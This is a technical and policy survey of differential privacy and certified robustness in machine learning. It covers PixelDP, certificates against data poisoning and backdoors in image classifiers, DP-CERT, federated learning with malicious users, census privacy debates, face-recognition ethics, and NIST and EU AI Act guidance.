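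Huang and colleagues accept that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for meaning. A language model could be used to turn each text into a list of numbers, and the certificate could use the distance between the lists. But which texts come out as close in meaning varies between models, especially in specialized fields. Such a certificate would also depend on a neural network to measure the size of a change, and an attacker could look for texts that fool that network instead.

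## How are the two guarantees related, and can one model have both?

PixelDP, an early form of randomized smoothing, was an application of differential privacy. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treating an image as a database and its pixels as the records. If a classifier's noisy output is differentially private with respect to the pixels, a small change to the image can change the output only slightly.

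### Pixels as records

In PixelDP, two images are neighbours if the change from one to the other has an ℓ2 norm of at most L. The program adds Gaussian noise to the image, runs the network on many noisy copies and averages each class's score. By the post-processing rule, the scores have the same ε and δ as the noisy image, whatever the network does in between. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the definition limits their averages just as it limits probabilities:

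average score for the original image ≤ e^ε × average score for the altered image + δ

The same holds with the two images swapped. If the top class has an average score of t and the runner-up has r, an attack can lower t to (t − δ)/e^ε at worst and raise r to e^ε × r + δ at most. The top class is certain to stay ahead if

t > e^(2ε) × r + (1 + e^ε) × δ

Suppose "cat" scores 0.85 and "dog" 0.15, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The right-hand side is 0.54, which is below 0.85, so no attack of size L can change the label. Under any such attack, "cat" scores at least 0.49 and "dog" at most 0.30.

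A δ of 0.05 would be dangerously large for privacy, but here it only takes up part of the margin between the two scores. The certificate can fail only because the program estimates the averages from a sample.

The textbook formula for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives an attack size L of εσ/√(2 ln(1.25/δ)), or about 0.2σ in this example. The later smoothing theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives 1.04σ for the same two numbers. Part of the gap arises because ε and δ were not optimized here. The best pair is close to ε = 0.75 and δ = 0.057, which raises L to about 0.30σ.

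Closing most of the remaining gap requires the full trade-off curve. If the top class has a share p_A of the votes, an attack can reduce that share no lower than the value of the curve for Gaussian noise at α = 1 − p_A, with μ = (size of the change)/σ. This is exactly the worst case in the proof of the smoothing theorem. Deciding which of two datasets produced a noisy output is the same statistical problem as deciding which of two images produced a noisy copy. Lyu and colleagues built their adaptive form of smoothing on this equivalence.

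PixelDP was the first certified defence to work on ImageNet, though its radii were small. Lecuyer and colleagues put the noise inside a small separate network, trained to reproduce its input, and placed that network in front of an existing classifier. They certified 60% of images at a radius of 0.1 and lost 8.5 percentage points of clean accuracy.

### Certificates against poisoned training data

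In a poisoning attack, someone adds, removes or alters training records to make the model misclassify certain inputs. Differential privacy limits how much a few records can affect a model. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, used this limit to certify individual predictions. They trained many models on the same data, each with fresh noise, and took a majority vote. The argument is the same as for PixelDP, with training records in place of pixels and separately trained models in place of noisy copies.

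If δ = 0 and the attacker changes k records, the group rule puts kε in place of ε. The winning class then keeps its lead if

k < ln(p_A/p_B)/(2ε)

If 99% of the models vote for the winner and 1% for the runner-up, the certificate covers 22 records at ε = 0.1, two at ε = 1 and none at ε = 8. A privacy budget that many developers would accept can therefore give no certified protection against poisoning.

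Better accounting gives larger certificates. Liu and colleagues trained 1,000 models on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and reported a certified accuracy of 52% against 80 changed records, compared with 27% for the best earlier method. However, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) identifies an error in their proof. They assumed that all 80 records together can shift the sum of the gradients by at most one clipping norm, but each record can shift it by that much. The 52% is not a valid guarantee until someone recalculates it with the corrected bound.

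The 2026 paper also replaces the single (ε, δ) pair with a privacy profile, which lists the smallest valid δ for every ε, and tightens the result further by treating additions and removals separately. Its CIFAR-10 experiments use a noise multiplier of 3, a batch size of 128 and at least eight passes over 50,000 images. With these settings, each step is almost as private as a full-batch step with a noise multiplier of 3/(128/50,000), or about 1,170. Over the 3,125 steps of an eight-pass run, each changed record then adds about 0.048 to μ.

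By this rough estimate, such training can certify a prediction against about 49 added or removed images, or 0.1% of the training set, if 99% of the models agree. If 90% agree, it can certify against about 27. The number of models also limits the certificate, as the number of noisy copies does in smoothing. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models can certify only about 51 changes.

Using many models for these votes also weakens the privacy guarantee. By the same approximation, one such model has an ε of about 0.15 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but releasing 1,000 of them gives an ε of about 7. The developer also has to train all those models, which Liu and colleagues expect will restrict the method to systems especially sensitive to attack.

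Deep Partition Aggregation, an older method, needs no noise. It splits the training data into parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote. An added or removed record affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. With 100 parts, a unanimous prediction stays the same after up to 49 such changes, but each model learns from only a hundredth of the data.

### Backdoors

A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the input. The attacker might add training photographs of cats with a small sticker, labeled "dog", and later add the same sticker to a new photograph of a cat. A poisoning certificate doesn't cover the change to the new photograph, and a smoothing certificate assumes that the model hasn't been tampered with.

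The 2026 paper covers both changes with one vote. Each vote comes from a newly trained model that classifies a noisy copy of the input, and a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss from training and from the input noise. When both are approximately Gaussian, the sizes combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. For the CIFAR-10 settings above, the prediction is safe if

√((0.048 × changed records)² + (input change/σ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p_A)

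With σ = 0.5 and 99% of the votes, this allows about 44 changed records together with an input change of 0.5. Without the input change, the limit was 49, so covering both attacks lowers it by only about five records. The approximation is only a guide, and the paper's certificates come from combining the exact profiles numerically.

The numerical method also works for combinations that are not Gaussian. For Deep Partition Aggregation with N parts and R changed records, the combined profile is

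δ_total(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) × δ_input(ε)

The paper demonstrates these certificates on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with a network pretrained on ImageNet. Nobody has yet shown that they are practical for large models, where even a second training run may cost too much.

### Why private training does not make predictions robust

PixelDP limits how much a trained model's answer can change when the pixels of its input image change. DP-SGD limits what the model's parameters reveal about the training data. Neither method provides the other's guarantee. Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* that a deployed model faces both attacks that extract training data and attacks that alter its inputs, so a developer who uses only one of these defences leaves the model exposed to the other kind of attack.

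A model can have one guarantee without the other. A classifier written without looking at any data has an ε of 0, even if changing one pixel can fool it. A classifier that stores every training image and returns the label of the nearest one can be robust when the classes are far apart, but anyone who obtains it also obtains the entire dataset.

In *Augment then Smooth*, Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023) trained networks with DP-SGD at ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, then certified them using ordinary randomized smoothing with σ = 0.25. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 was 3.3%, compared with 9.5% for a network trained without privacy. On handwritten digits, the private network did slightly better than the ordinary one, with 88.3% against 83.6%. Private training therefore doesn't consistently help or harm robustness.

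Clipping may explain some of the weakness, because it can keep the network from learning difficult examples properly. Wu and colleagues measured how steeply the loss rises as the input changes. Under DP-SGD, the slope was gentle for most digits but very steep for a separate group, so small changes are more likely to make the network misclassify the digits in that group.

### Why robust training can leak more

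Adversarial training tries to keep a model's prediction constant in a small region around each input, but it can do this only for the training examples. Strobel and Shokri explain that this gives each example more influence on the model, because the example shapes the decision boundary all around itself. If the prediction withstands small changes to one photograph much better than it does for similar photographs, an attacker can infer that the photograph was probably in the training data.

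In 2019, Song and colleagues compared ordinary training with several kinds of robust training on CIFAR-10 and found that membership inference worked better against the robust networks. Strobel and Shokri conclude that existing robustness methods that change training all seem to have this problem, but that nobody knows whether it is unavoidable.

The evidence concerns robust training without differential privacy. If the developer clips the total contribution of each person's record and adds the right amount of noise, the proven ε holds for any loss, including an adversarial one. Adversarial examples and noisy copies are made from private images, so they have to count as part of the original record. If the developer treated ten altered copies of a photograph as separate records, that photograph could shift the gradient sum by up to ten times the clipping norm.

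Robustness to poisoning is more closely related to privacy, because both require that the model depend little on any small set of training records. Strobel and Shokri are cautiously optimistic that methods for one will help with the other.

### Training one model for both

Wu and colleagues solve the problem of altered copies with a simple change to DP-SGD. Their framework, DP-CERT, has these steps:

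1. Make a few copies of each training image, with Gaussian noise of the same σ that smoothing will use later.
2. Average the gradients of the original and its copies.
3. Clip this average to the clipping norm, then add the usual noise to the sum over the batch.
4. After training, classify new images by randomized smoothing.

Since the developer clips after averaging, one person's image contributes at most one clipping norm, however many copies there are. The privacy accounting is therefore the same as for ordinary DP-SGD. Smoothing the finished model is post-processing, so it uses no additional privacy budget.

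Wu and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on the two simpler datasets. For CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned a vision transformer that had learned from ImageNet, so the guarantee there covers only the CIFAR-10 images. The table gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, with σ = 0.25 and, for both private methods, ε = 3:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DP-SGD | DP-CERT with Gaussian noise |
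|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.1%, 83.6% | 98.1%, 88.3% | 98.1%, 95.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 89.3%, 55.5% | 85.9%, 53.2% | 84.8%, 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8%, 9.5% | 89.7%, 3.3% | 87.6%, 41.8% |

On CIFAR-10, private training lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points, and training on noisy copies of the images lowers it by another 2. Wu and colleagues measured these losses without smoothing, which usually lowers clean accuracy further, so the full loss is probably larger.

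The table also understates how much privacy reduces certified accuracy, because the ordinary networks never trained on noisy images. A non-private smoothed classifier that Sun and colleagues tested at the same σ certified 57.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, while DP-CERT certified 41.8% at half that radius. The two systems use different networks, so only part of this gap is due to privacy.

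More elaborate training helped little. Wu and colleagues tried adversarial examples and two extra loss terms, but the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only to 44.3%. The number of noisy copies also made little difference, so they recommend using few. This limits the extra computation in training, since each copy needs its own gradient. Each certificate still takes many runs of the network to compute.

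Earlier systems combined the guarantees in more complicated ways. Phan and colleagues, for example, added noise to the images before training and made adversarial examples only from the noisy versions, so these examples revealed nothing about the originals beyond what the noisy versions did. At a radius of 0.7 on CIFAR-10, the best version of DP-CERT had a certified accuracy more than 250% higher than that of the strongest earlier system, TransDenoiser. But Wu and colleagues took TransDenoiser's results from its paper because they had no usable code for it, and the two systems started from different pretrained networks.

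One model can therefore have both guarantees, at least for small images and small radii. It does not automatically get a poisoning certificate, because DP-CERT's votes come from a single trained model's predictions on noisy copies of an input, while a poisoning certificate needs votes from many training runs.

### Can a system also resist malicious participants?

Combining the guarantees becomes harder when the data stays with many users and some of them are malicious. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023) argue in *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* that under worst-case assumptions, no system can be private for every user, robust to corrupted contributions and efficient at once. Here privacy covers all of a user's data, and robustness concerns what participants send during training, not altered inputs to the finished model.

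Their main theoretical evidence is a lower limit for a basic task, estimating the average of the users' data. Nobody trusts the server, so each user adds noise before sending anything, which is known as local differential privacy. A share η of the n users may send whatever they like. Apart from constants and logarithms, the expected squared error is at least

η/ε² + d/(ε² × n) + η × G²

Here d is the number of values in each user's data, and G² measures how much honest users differ from one another. The second term comes from privacy alone and the third from robustness alone. The first is added only when a model has both guarantees. Halving ε makes this first term four times as large, unless the share of malicious users also falls to a quarter.

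The two settings differ in who adds the noise, so this does not necessarily contradict the idea that privacy and resistance to poisoning go together. In DP-SGD, a trusted developer adds noise once to the sum. With local differential privacy, each user adds noise to their own message, which makes malicious messages much harder for the server to recognize.

The case for efficiency as the third part of the conflict is weaker because it rests mainly on the slowness of known methods. One method that reaches the lower limit takes time that grows exponentially with the number of malicious users, and its developers tested it on a model with only 69 parameters. A later method, CAF, avoids the exponential growth, but its running time still rises with the cube of the number of parameters, which is 10²¹ for a model with 10 million. Current methods are therefore impractical for large models, but these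 figures don't rule out a fast method, and CAF was already a large improvement.

Deployed systems seem to give up one of the three. Allouah and colleagues describe groups of hospitals that train diagnostic models with an ε of about 1 to 3, in about the same time as ordinary centralized training. In one experiment, poisoning 10% of the hospitals reduced a pneumonia classifier's accuracy from 85% to below chance. In another, two malicious phones made a keyboard model suggest the attacker's words 94% of the time, despite differential privacy. The group rule helps explain this, because keyboard systems of this kind have budgets of up to about 10, and two users at ε = 10 have a combined ε of 20, which barely limits their joint influence on the model. Networks of self-driving vehicles give up privacy instead, because their updates have to arrive within a tenth of a second.

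Allouah and colleagues propose dropping worst-case assumptions that don't fit the application. A system might rely on an intermediary to shuffle users' messages honestly, or assume that attackers cannot all coordinate. Pairs of users can also share a secret random number. One user adds it to their message and the other subtracts it, which hides both messages but cancels in the total, so the total needs less noise.

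These relaxations can recover much of the lost accuracy, but the guarantee then depends on the intermediary or the other users behaving as assumed. Allouah and colleagues want developers to state which parties the system relies on, which attacks it covers, and how much computation and communication it needs. Otherwise, an ε that holds only if the shuffler is honest could look identical to one that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

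## Do these guarantees limit social harm?

In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork describes the guarantee as a data holder's promise to each person in the data that allowing a study to use their data will not affect them, "adversely or otherwise", whatever other information is available.

Differential privacy limits only the harm that comes from taking part in a study. Suppose a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer responds by raising premiums for smokers, including Mary. She would pay just as much if she had stayed out of the study, because the researchers would have found the link without her. Dwork therefore attributes the harm to the finding, not to Mary's participation. The finding may also help her, for example by persuading her to quit.

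*Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2017), an introduction for non-technical readers, gives an example of such a harm. John takes part in a survey about income and health, and fears that his HIV status or income will leak and that he will then pay more for life insurance or be refused a mortgage. Suppose a lender would turn him down with probability 5% if he stayed out of the survey. If he takes part, differential privacy with δ = 0 limits that probability to at most 13.6% at ε = 1, but the limit rises above 99.9% at ε = 8.

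The promise is literally true only at ε = 0, when the data has no influence on the results. Dwork calls the choice of ε "a social question", partly because a person's records are in many databases and the privacy losses add up over a lifetime.

### Learning about a group

In 2021, as the US Census Bureau prepared to use differential privacy for the 2020 census, researchers argued publicly over whether facts about a group can violate a member's privacy. Christopher Kenny and others had predicted the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. Their method combines how common each surname is in different ethnic groups with the ethnic makeup of each census block. The predictions were about as accurate with the Bureau's differentially private data as with the 2010 census data. Kenny and his colleagues concluded that the new system might not protect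 everyone's privacy.

Ten specialists, including Dwork, objected in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021). They compare the prediction to telling a smoker that he has a higher risk of cancer. The research behind that conclusion may be older than he is, in which case it cannot have exposed his medical records. Calling it a breach of his privacy would be "to define science to be a privacy attack". The race prediction also comes from a general pattern, and it can change when a person moves. In their view, the test showed that the system worked, because the system preserved the pattern while protecting each person's answers. They add that the Bureau's protections in 2010 were so weak that using them was roughly equivalent to publishing nearly three quarters of the responses.

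Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2024), in *Census officials must constructively engage with independent evaluations*, reply that reconstructing people's records from published tables, the threat that led the Bureau to change its system, is also a form of statistical inference. Whether either kind of inference counts as disclosure depends on the definition, and they point out that the Bureau's own reconstruction experiment did not compare results with and without a person's record. Their own work had instead measured how much statistics about small areas raise an attacker's confidence about a person's race.

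Both sides can be right about what they measure. Suppose 95 of a block's 100 residents belong to a group that makes up 12% of the country. Someone who knows nothing about the block would estimate a 12% chance that a resident belongs to the group, and the published table raises that estimate to 95%. If one of the 95 had not answered, the table would show 94 out of 99, which is still about 95%, so almost none of the increase comes from that resident's own answer.

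The comparison with and without one record is the right one for a person deciding whether to join a study. An agency can't use it to decide whether to publish tables about single blocks at all. That decision matters more in a census, where people are legally required to answer.

The usual amount of noise does little to prevent harm to a whole group. In *Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy*, Clark, Garfinkel and claffy imagine 100 firms that each report what share of their computers have the latest security update. If the true average is zero, every firm looks negligent. At ε = 1, the noise changes the average by less than 0.03 about 95% of the time, so readers can still tell that few, if any, of the computers have the update. Clark and colleagues call this "guilt by association" and note that firms may refuse to share data because of it.

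### Who answers for the harm

Seeman and Susser (2024), in *Between Privacy and Utility*, argue that differential privacy can protect the data holder from criticism more than it protects the people in the data. They imagine a hospital system that studies a genetic disease in a small group of patients. A technology company negotiates the queries and the privacy budget with the researchers, then runs the analysis with differential privacy. The patients consent because they are told that the system will not reveal sensitive information about their disease status.

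A life insurer then combines the published results with data on consumer spending, identifies people with the disease and raises their premiums. The patients say the company broke its promise. The company answers that the system worked as intended, because the insurer could have drawn similar conclusions without the study. It adds that the insurer acted on predicted risk, so people without the disease may also be paying more.

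Seeman and Susser object that the company's defence, even if entirely correct about ε, leaves out most of the decisions that put the patients at risk. In the usual setting, the analysis measures how much a new release from an existing database adds to what an attacker knows. It doesn't cover whether the hospital should have collected the data, or who should control it. It also leaves out any exact statistics about the disease that the hospital published earlier, which the insurer could use too.

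The definition also concerns individuals, while many harms happen to people because they resemble others. American Express once cut a customer's credit limit because his shopping resembled that of people who had not paid their bills on time. A differentially private analysis could find the same pattern. Seeman and Susser think data ethics and policy most need to prevent harmful inferences like this one.

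Their most practical criticism is that a data holder can measure exactly how much accuracy it would lose by lowering the privacy budget ε, but can only guess how much harm raising it might do. Organizations therefore tend to decide how accurate the results must be and then pick the smallest ε that allows it, as the Census Bureau did. Nothing in this process limits how large ε can get. In the hospital example, a national clinical trial later fails to reproduce the noisy results, and the obvious remedy is to raise ε.

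The patients can only accept the terms or stay out of the study. To judge their risk, they would need to know how unusual their records are, which the company cannot easily tell them. Patients who already know that insurers use such studies may stay out, while less informed patients take part. If something goes wrong, the company can say that it disclosed its method and ε in advance.

Seeman and Susser still consider differential privacy a major advance. They accept that it withstands attacks that defeated older methods, that privacy losses can be added up across releases, and that analysts can correct for the noise because the method need not be secret. They also say that the problems they describe don't follow automatically from the mathematics, and that other privacy techniques share some of them. They want differential privacy to be seen as harm reduction, which makes disclosure less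 likely but not impossible.

They propose several rules:

- Data holders should describe the remaining risks in concrete terms, for instance by attacking their own releases and publishing the results, as the Census Bureau did.
- The people in the data should help experts set an upper limit on the budget and choose the queries.
- Regulators should require other protections wherever differential privacy misses a relevant harm.
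- Anyone who defends a release as useful should say who benefits. Medical research has a stronger claim than better-targeted advertising.

The hospital example is hypothetical, and Seeman and Susser don't show how often companies use differential privacy to justify collecting more data. Without differential privacy, a company might collect less data, or it might collect the same data and protect it worse. Their argument for a ceiling on ε doesn't depend on which of these would happen, because it is based on who chooses the privacy budget and what that party can measure.

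Cyffers, who defends differential privacy against most of its critics, shares some of these worries. Supporters often argue that differential privacy lets organizations use data they otherwise couldn't. Cyffers considers this argument dangerous if it treats privacy merely as a means to wider data collection. Cyffers also concedes that some tasks, such as surveillance and predicting which advertisement a person will click, are incompatible with privacy because the model's purpose is to predict what people want to hide. Using differential privacy for these tasks is "privacy-washing". A developer might train such a model with a small, valid ε, but ε doesn't measure the harm caused by using the model on people.

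### The charge of misuse

A different group of critics accepts the definition and objects to how developers apply it. In *The Limits of Differential Privacy*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia (2021) argue that differential privacy suits noisy answers to statistical questions, but that developers misuse it when they apply it to publishing individual records, collecting data continuously or training models. They say developers keep the results useful in these cases by choosing an ε too large to guarantee much privacy. Apple reportedly used an ε of 6 on its computers and 14 on its phones, and Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, called values as high as 14 pointless.

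They make these complaints about machine learning:

- Developers avoid reporting a large ε by allowing a δ above zero. Abadi and colleagues set δ on the order of 1 divided by the number of records, a level that Dwork and Roth's textbook calls very dangerous.
- Accuracy still suffers. On CIFAR-10, Abadi and colleagues' model fell from 86% without privacy to 73% at ε = 8 and 67% at ε = 2.
- In federated learning, phones or other devices train on their own data and send only model updates to a server. Useful models there need an ε of 50 to 100.
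- Hiding one record on a phone protects its owner very little if every record on the phone is about the owner.

The complaint about δ is the weakest, because the textbook's warning is about procedures that may publish whole records, and DP-SGD, which adds Gaussian noise, doesn't do that. A smaller δ would still be better practice.

Developers have since reduced the accuracy loss, but mostly by starting from models trained on public data. Wu and colleagues' private CIFAR-10 model reached 89.7% accuracy at ε = 3 after pretraining on ImageNet. Without public data, the loss can still be large. Cyffers reports 39.2% accuracy for a fully private ImageNet model at ε = 8, compared with about 90% for the best non-private models.

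The criticism of federated learning was fair, but later work has partly addressed it. Google's private keyboard model has a device-level privacy guarantee with an ε of about 3.4, although the model is small and its task is easier than most.

Cyffers argues more broadly that a large ε from careful accounting shows that nobody yet knows how to do the task privately, not that the measure has failed. Cyffers also argues that critics tend to demand more evidence from differential privacy than from its rivals. InstaHide, for example, was supposed to hide training images by mixing them together. Its promoters continued to advertise its privacy after researchers showed that an attacker can fully reconstruct the images. Cyffers wants anyone who claims to protect data without differential privacy to justify that claim, instead of leaving others to find an attack.

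This is a good reason to prefer differential privacy to methods without a proof, but it doesn't excuse a company that advertises an ε of 14 as strong protection. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues are right that repeated collection uses up the privacy budget, and Cyffers agrees with them about Apple's daily allowance. The wider dispute over alternatives continued after their article, and *Comment to Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023)* defends the Census Bureau, arguing that differential privacy was its only realistic choice for 2020.

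### Who benefits from a robust system

A certified classifier protects whoever relies on its answer being stable, such as a driver whose car has to read a tampered-with road sign or a patient whose scan someone has altered. Researchers usually have such people in mind. *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) reviews 91 papers on attacks and defences from a large machine learning conference in 2020, which required a statement on the wider effects of each paper. Of the 88 papers with such a statement, 62 treated robustness as good whatever the system was for. Only 36 named an application, mainly self-driving vehicles and healthcare.

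But the person who alters the input may be the one who needs protection. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, make this argument about face recognition. A system cannot tell whether someone in a mask is a protester or a bank robber, and a defence that helps it see past the mask works equally well on both. In their example, a state uses face recognition against a peaceful protest:

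1. The protesters wear masks, and the state adopts software that recognizes partly covered faces.
2. The protesters wear clothing with patterns that confuse the software, and the state makes its model robust to them.
3. The protesters turn to specially printed glasses, and the state identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

Each defence makes the model more robust, and the protesters end up under more invasive surveillance. The example is invented, but *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) lists surveillance among the applications that need lasting protection from adversarial examples.

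The same argument applies to privacy. Albert, Penney and colleagues point out that membership inference can help people find out whether a face recognition company used their photographs, and perhaps take the company to court. Differential privacy with a small ε would block that test, making it harder to hold the company to account, even as it protected people from strangers who want to learn about them.

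Machine learning methods are so general that no technique for improving robustness works only in beneficial applications, according to a statement that Albert, Delano and colleagues quote from one of the conference papers. This is true, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to harden a particular system for a particular customer.

A stronger answer is that people can't rely on a model's weaknesses to protect them. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested Fawkes, a tool with more than 500,000 downloads, and a similar one called LowKey. Both slightly alter photographs before people post them, so that a model trained on those photographs will fail to recognize the same people in other photographs.

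The user has to act first. Once a company has copied a photograph from the web, the user can't change that copy, but the company can keep improving its model. It can run the public tool on other photographs and train its model to ignore the changes the tool makes. In tests on a collection of celebrity photographs, a model trained this way identified the protected people with high accuracy, without becoming less accurate on ordinary photographs. The company can also wait for a newer model. Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against a face recognition model from March 2021. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that the tools may leave people worse off, because someone who trusts them may post photographs they would otherwise keep private. They conclude that people's only hope is legislation that restricts face recognition.

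Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' result concerns photographs that people post online. Someone who wears patterned glasses in front of a camera has an advantage, because the operator must commit to a defence first and the wearer can then adapt to it. They acknowledge this difference, so the argument about protesters still holds for attacks on a system in use. Today's ℓ2 certificates hardly affect that contest, because their radii are far too small to cover glasses or a sticker on a road sign. A certificate against patches could cover both, and would help both the driver and the surveillance operator.

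Training with differential privacy would not stop face recognition either. In the system that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested, a network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the program looks for the closest match among the stored photographs. A company could train that network with differential privacy and still identify the people whose photographs it stores, because the matching uses those photographs directly.

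Albert, Penney and colleagues suggest rules modelled on proposals for the spyware industry. Vendors would check customers' human rights records, refuse to harden systems against protesters, and build in logs or automatic shutdown to make abuse harder. The team admits that voluntary rules have done little to stop spyware abuse. Both teams therefore rely on decisions about who may use a system and for what, and certificates cannot replace those decisions.

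### Official guidance and law

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's final advice to organizations that have to judge privacy claims. NIST wants buyers to be able to test claims such as a vendor's promise that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database.

The guidelines address part of Seeman and Susser's criticism. When NIST released the draft, it drew the parts of a privacy claim as a pyramid, with ε as the smallest block at the top and exposure during data collection as the largest at the bottom. NIST's presentation of the draft listed four hazards: misjudging ε, faulty algorithms, bias against some groups, and poor security, since differential privacy doesn't necessarily protect stored data from hackers. The guidelines discuss which values of ε are cautious but don't require any.

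NIST also maintains a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, updated in March 2025, that gives developers common names for attacks and describes possible defences. It lists differential privacy as a defence against attacks that extract information about training data, and adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as defences against altered inputs. It does not set values for ε or the certified radius.

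Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The Act doesn't set an ε or a certified radius, or require a proof, so a developer could try to comply with adversarial training and good test results alone.

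The Act also covers face recognition. It classifies many systems that identify people at a distance as high-risk, so those the law permits must meet the robustness requirement. It also bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet or security cameras, and restricts police use of live face recognition in public places. European lawmakers decided which uses to forbid before asking developers to make the remaining systems robust, an order that fits the argument of Albert, Penney and colleagues.

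None of these texts sets a number, so the party that gains from accuracy usually still chooses it. But a legal limit on ε would achieve little unless the law also set the privacy unit, δ and the period the budget covers. A required radius would similarly need a norm, a minimum certified accuracy and a description of the inputs to test.

### Harms that need other means

The table sorts the harms by what each guarantee can limit:

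| Harm | Does either guarantee limit it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A released model exposes a patient's diagnosis because the patient's record was in the training data | Differential privacy does, by an amount that depends on ε, δ and the unit | A ceiling on the total budget |
| An insurer raises premiums for everyone with a trait that a study linked to a disease | No | Rules on what insurers may consider |
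| A company collects data it has no good reason to hold, or loses it to hackers | No | Limits on collection, and security |
| A small change to a scan alters its classification | Certified robustness does, within the radius | Tests of ordinary accuracy, since a certificate can protect a wrong label |
| The police identify a peaceful protester by face recognition | No, and robustness can make it more likely | Limits on who may use the system and for what |
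| A model makes more mistakes about a small group | No, and training for either guarantee can make it worse | Separate measurements and fairness limits |

Developers can address the last of these harms during training. Yaghini and colleagues, for example, set a limit on the gap between groups during private training. They had to choose the groups and the measure of fairness themselves, because the privacy guarantee applies equally to every record.
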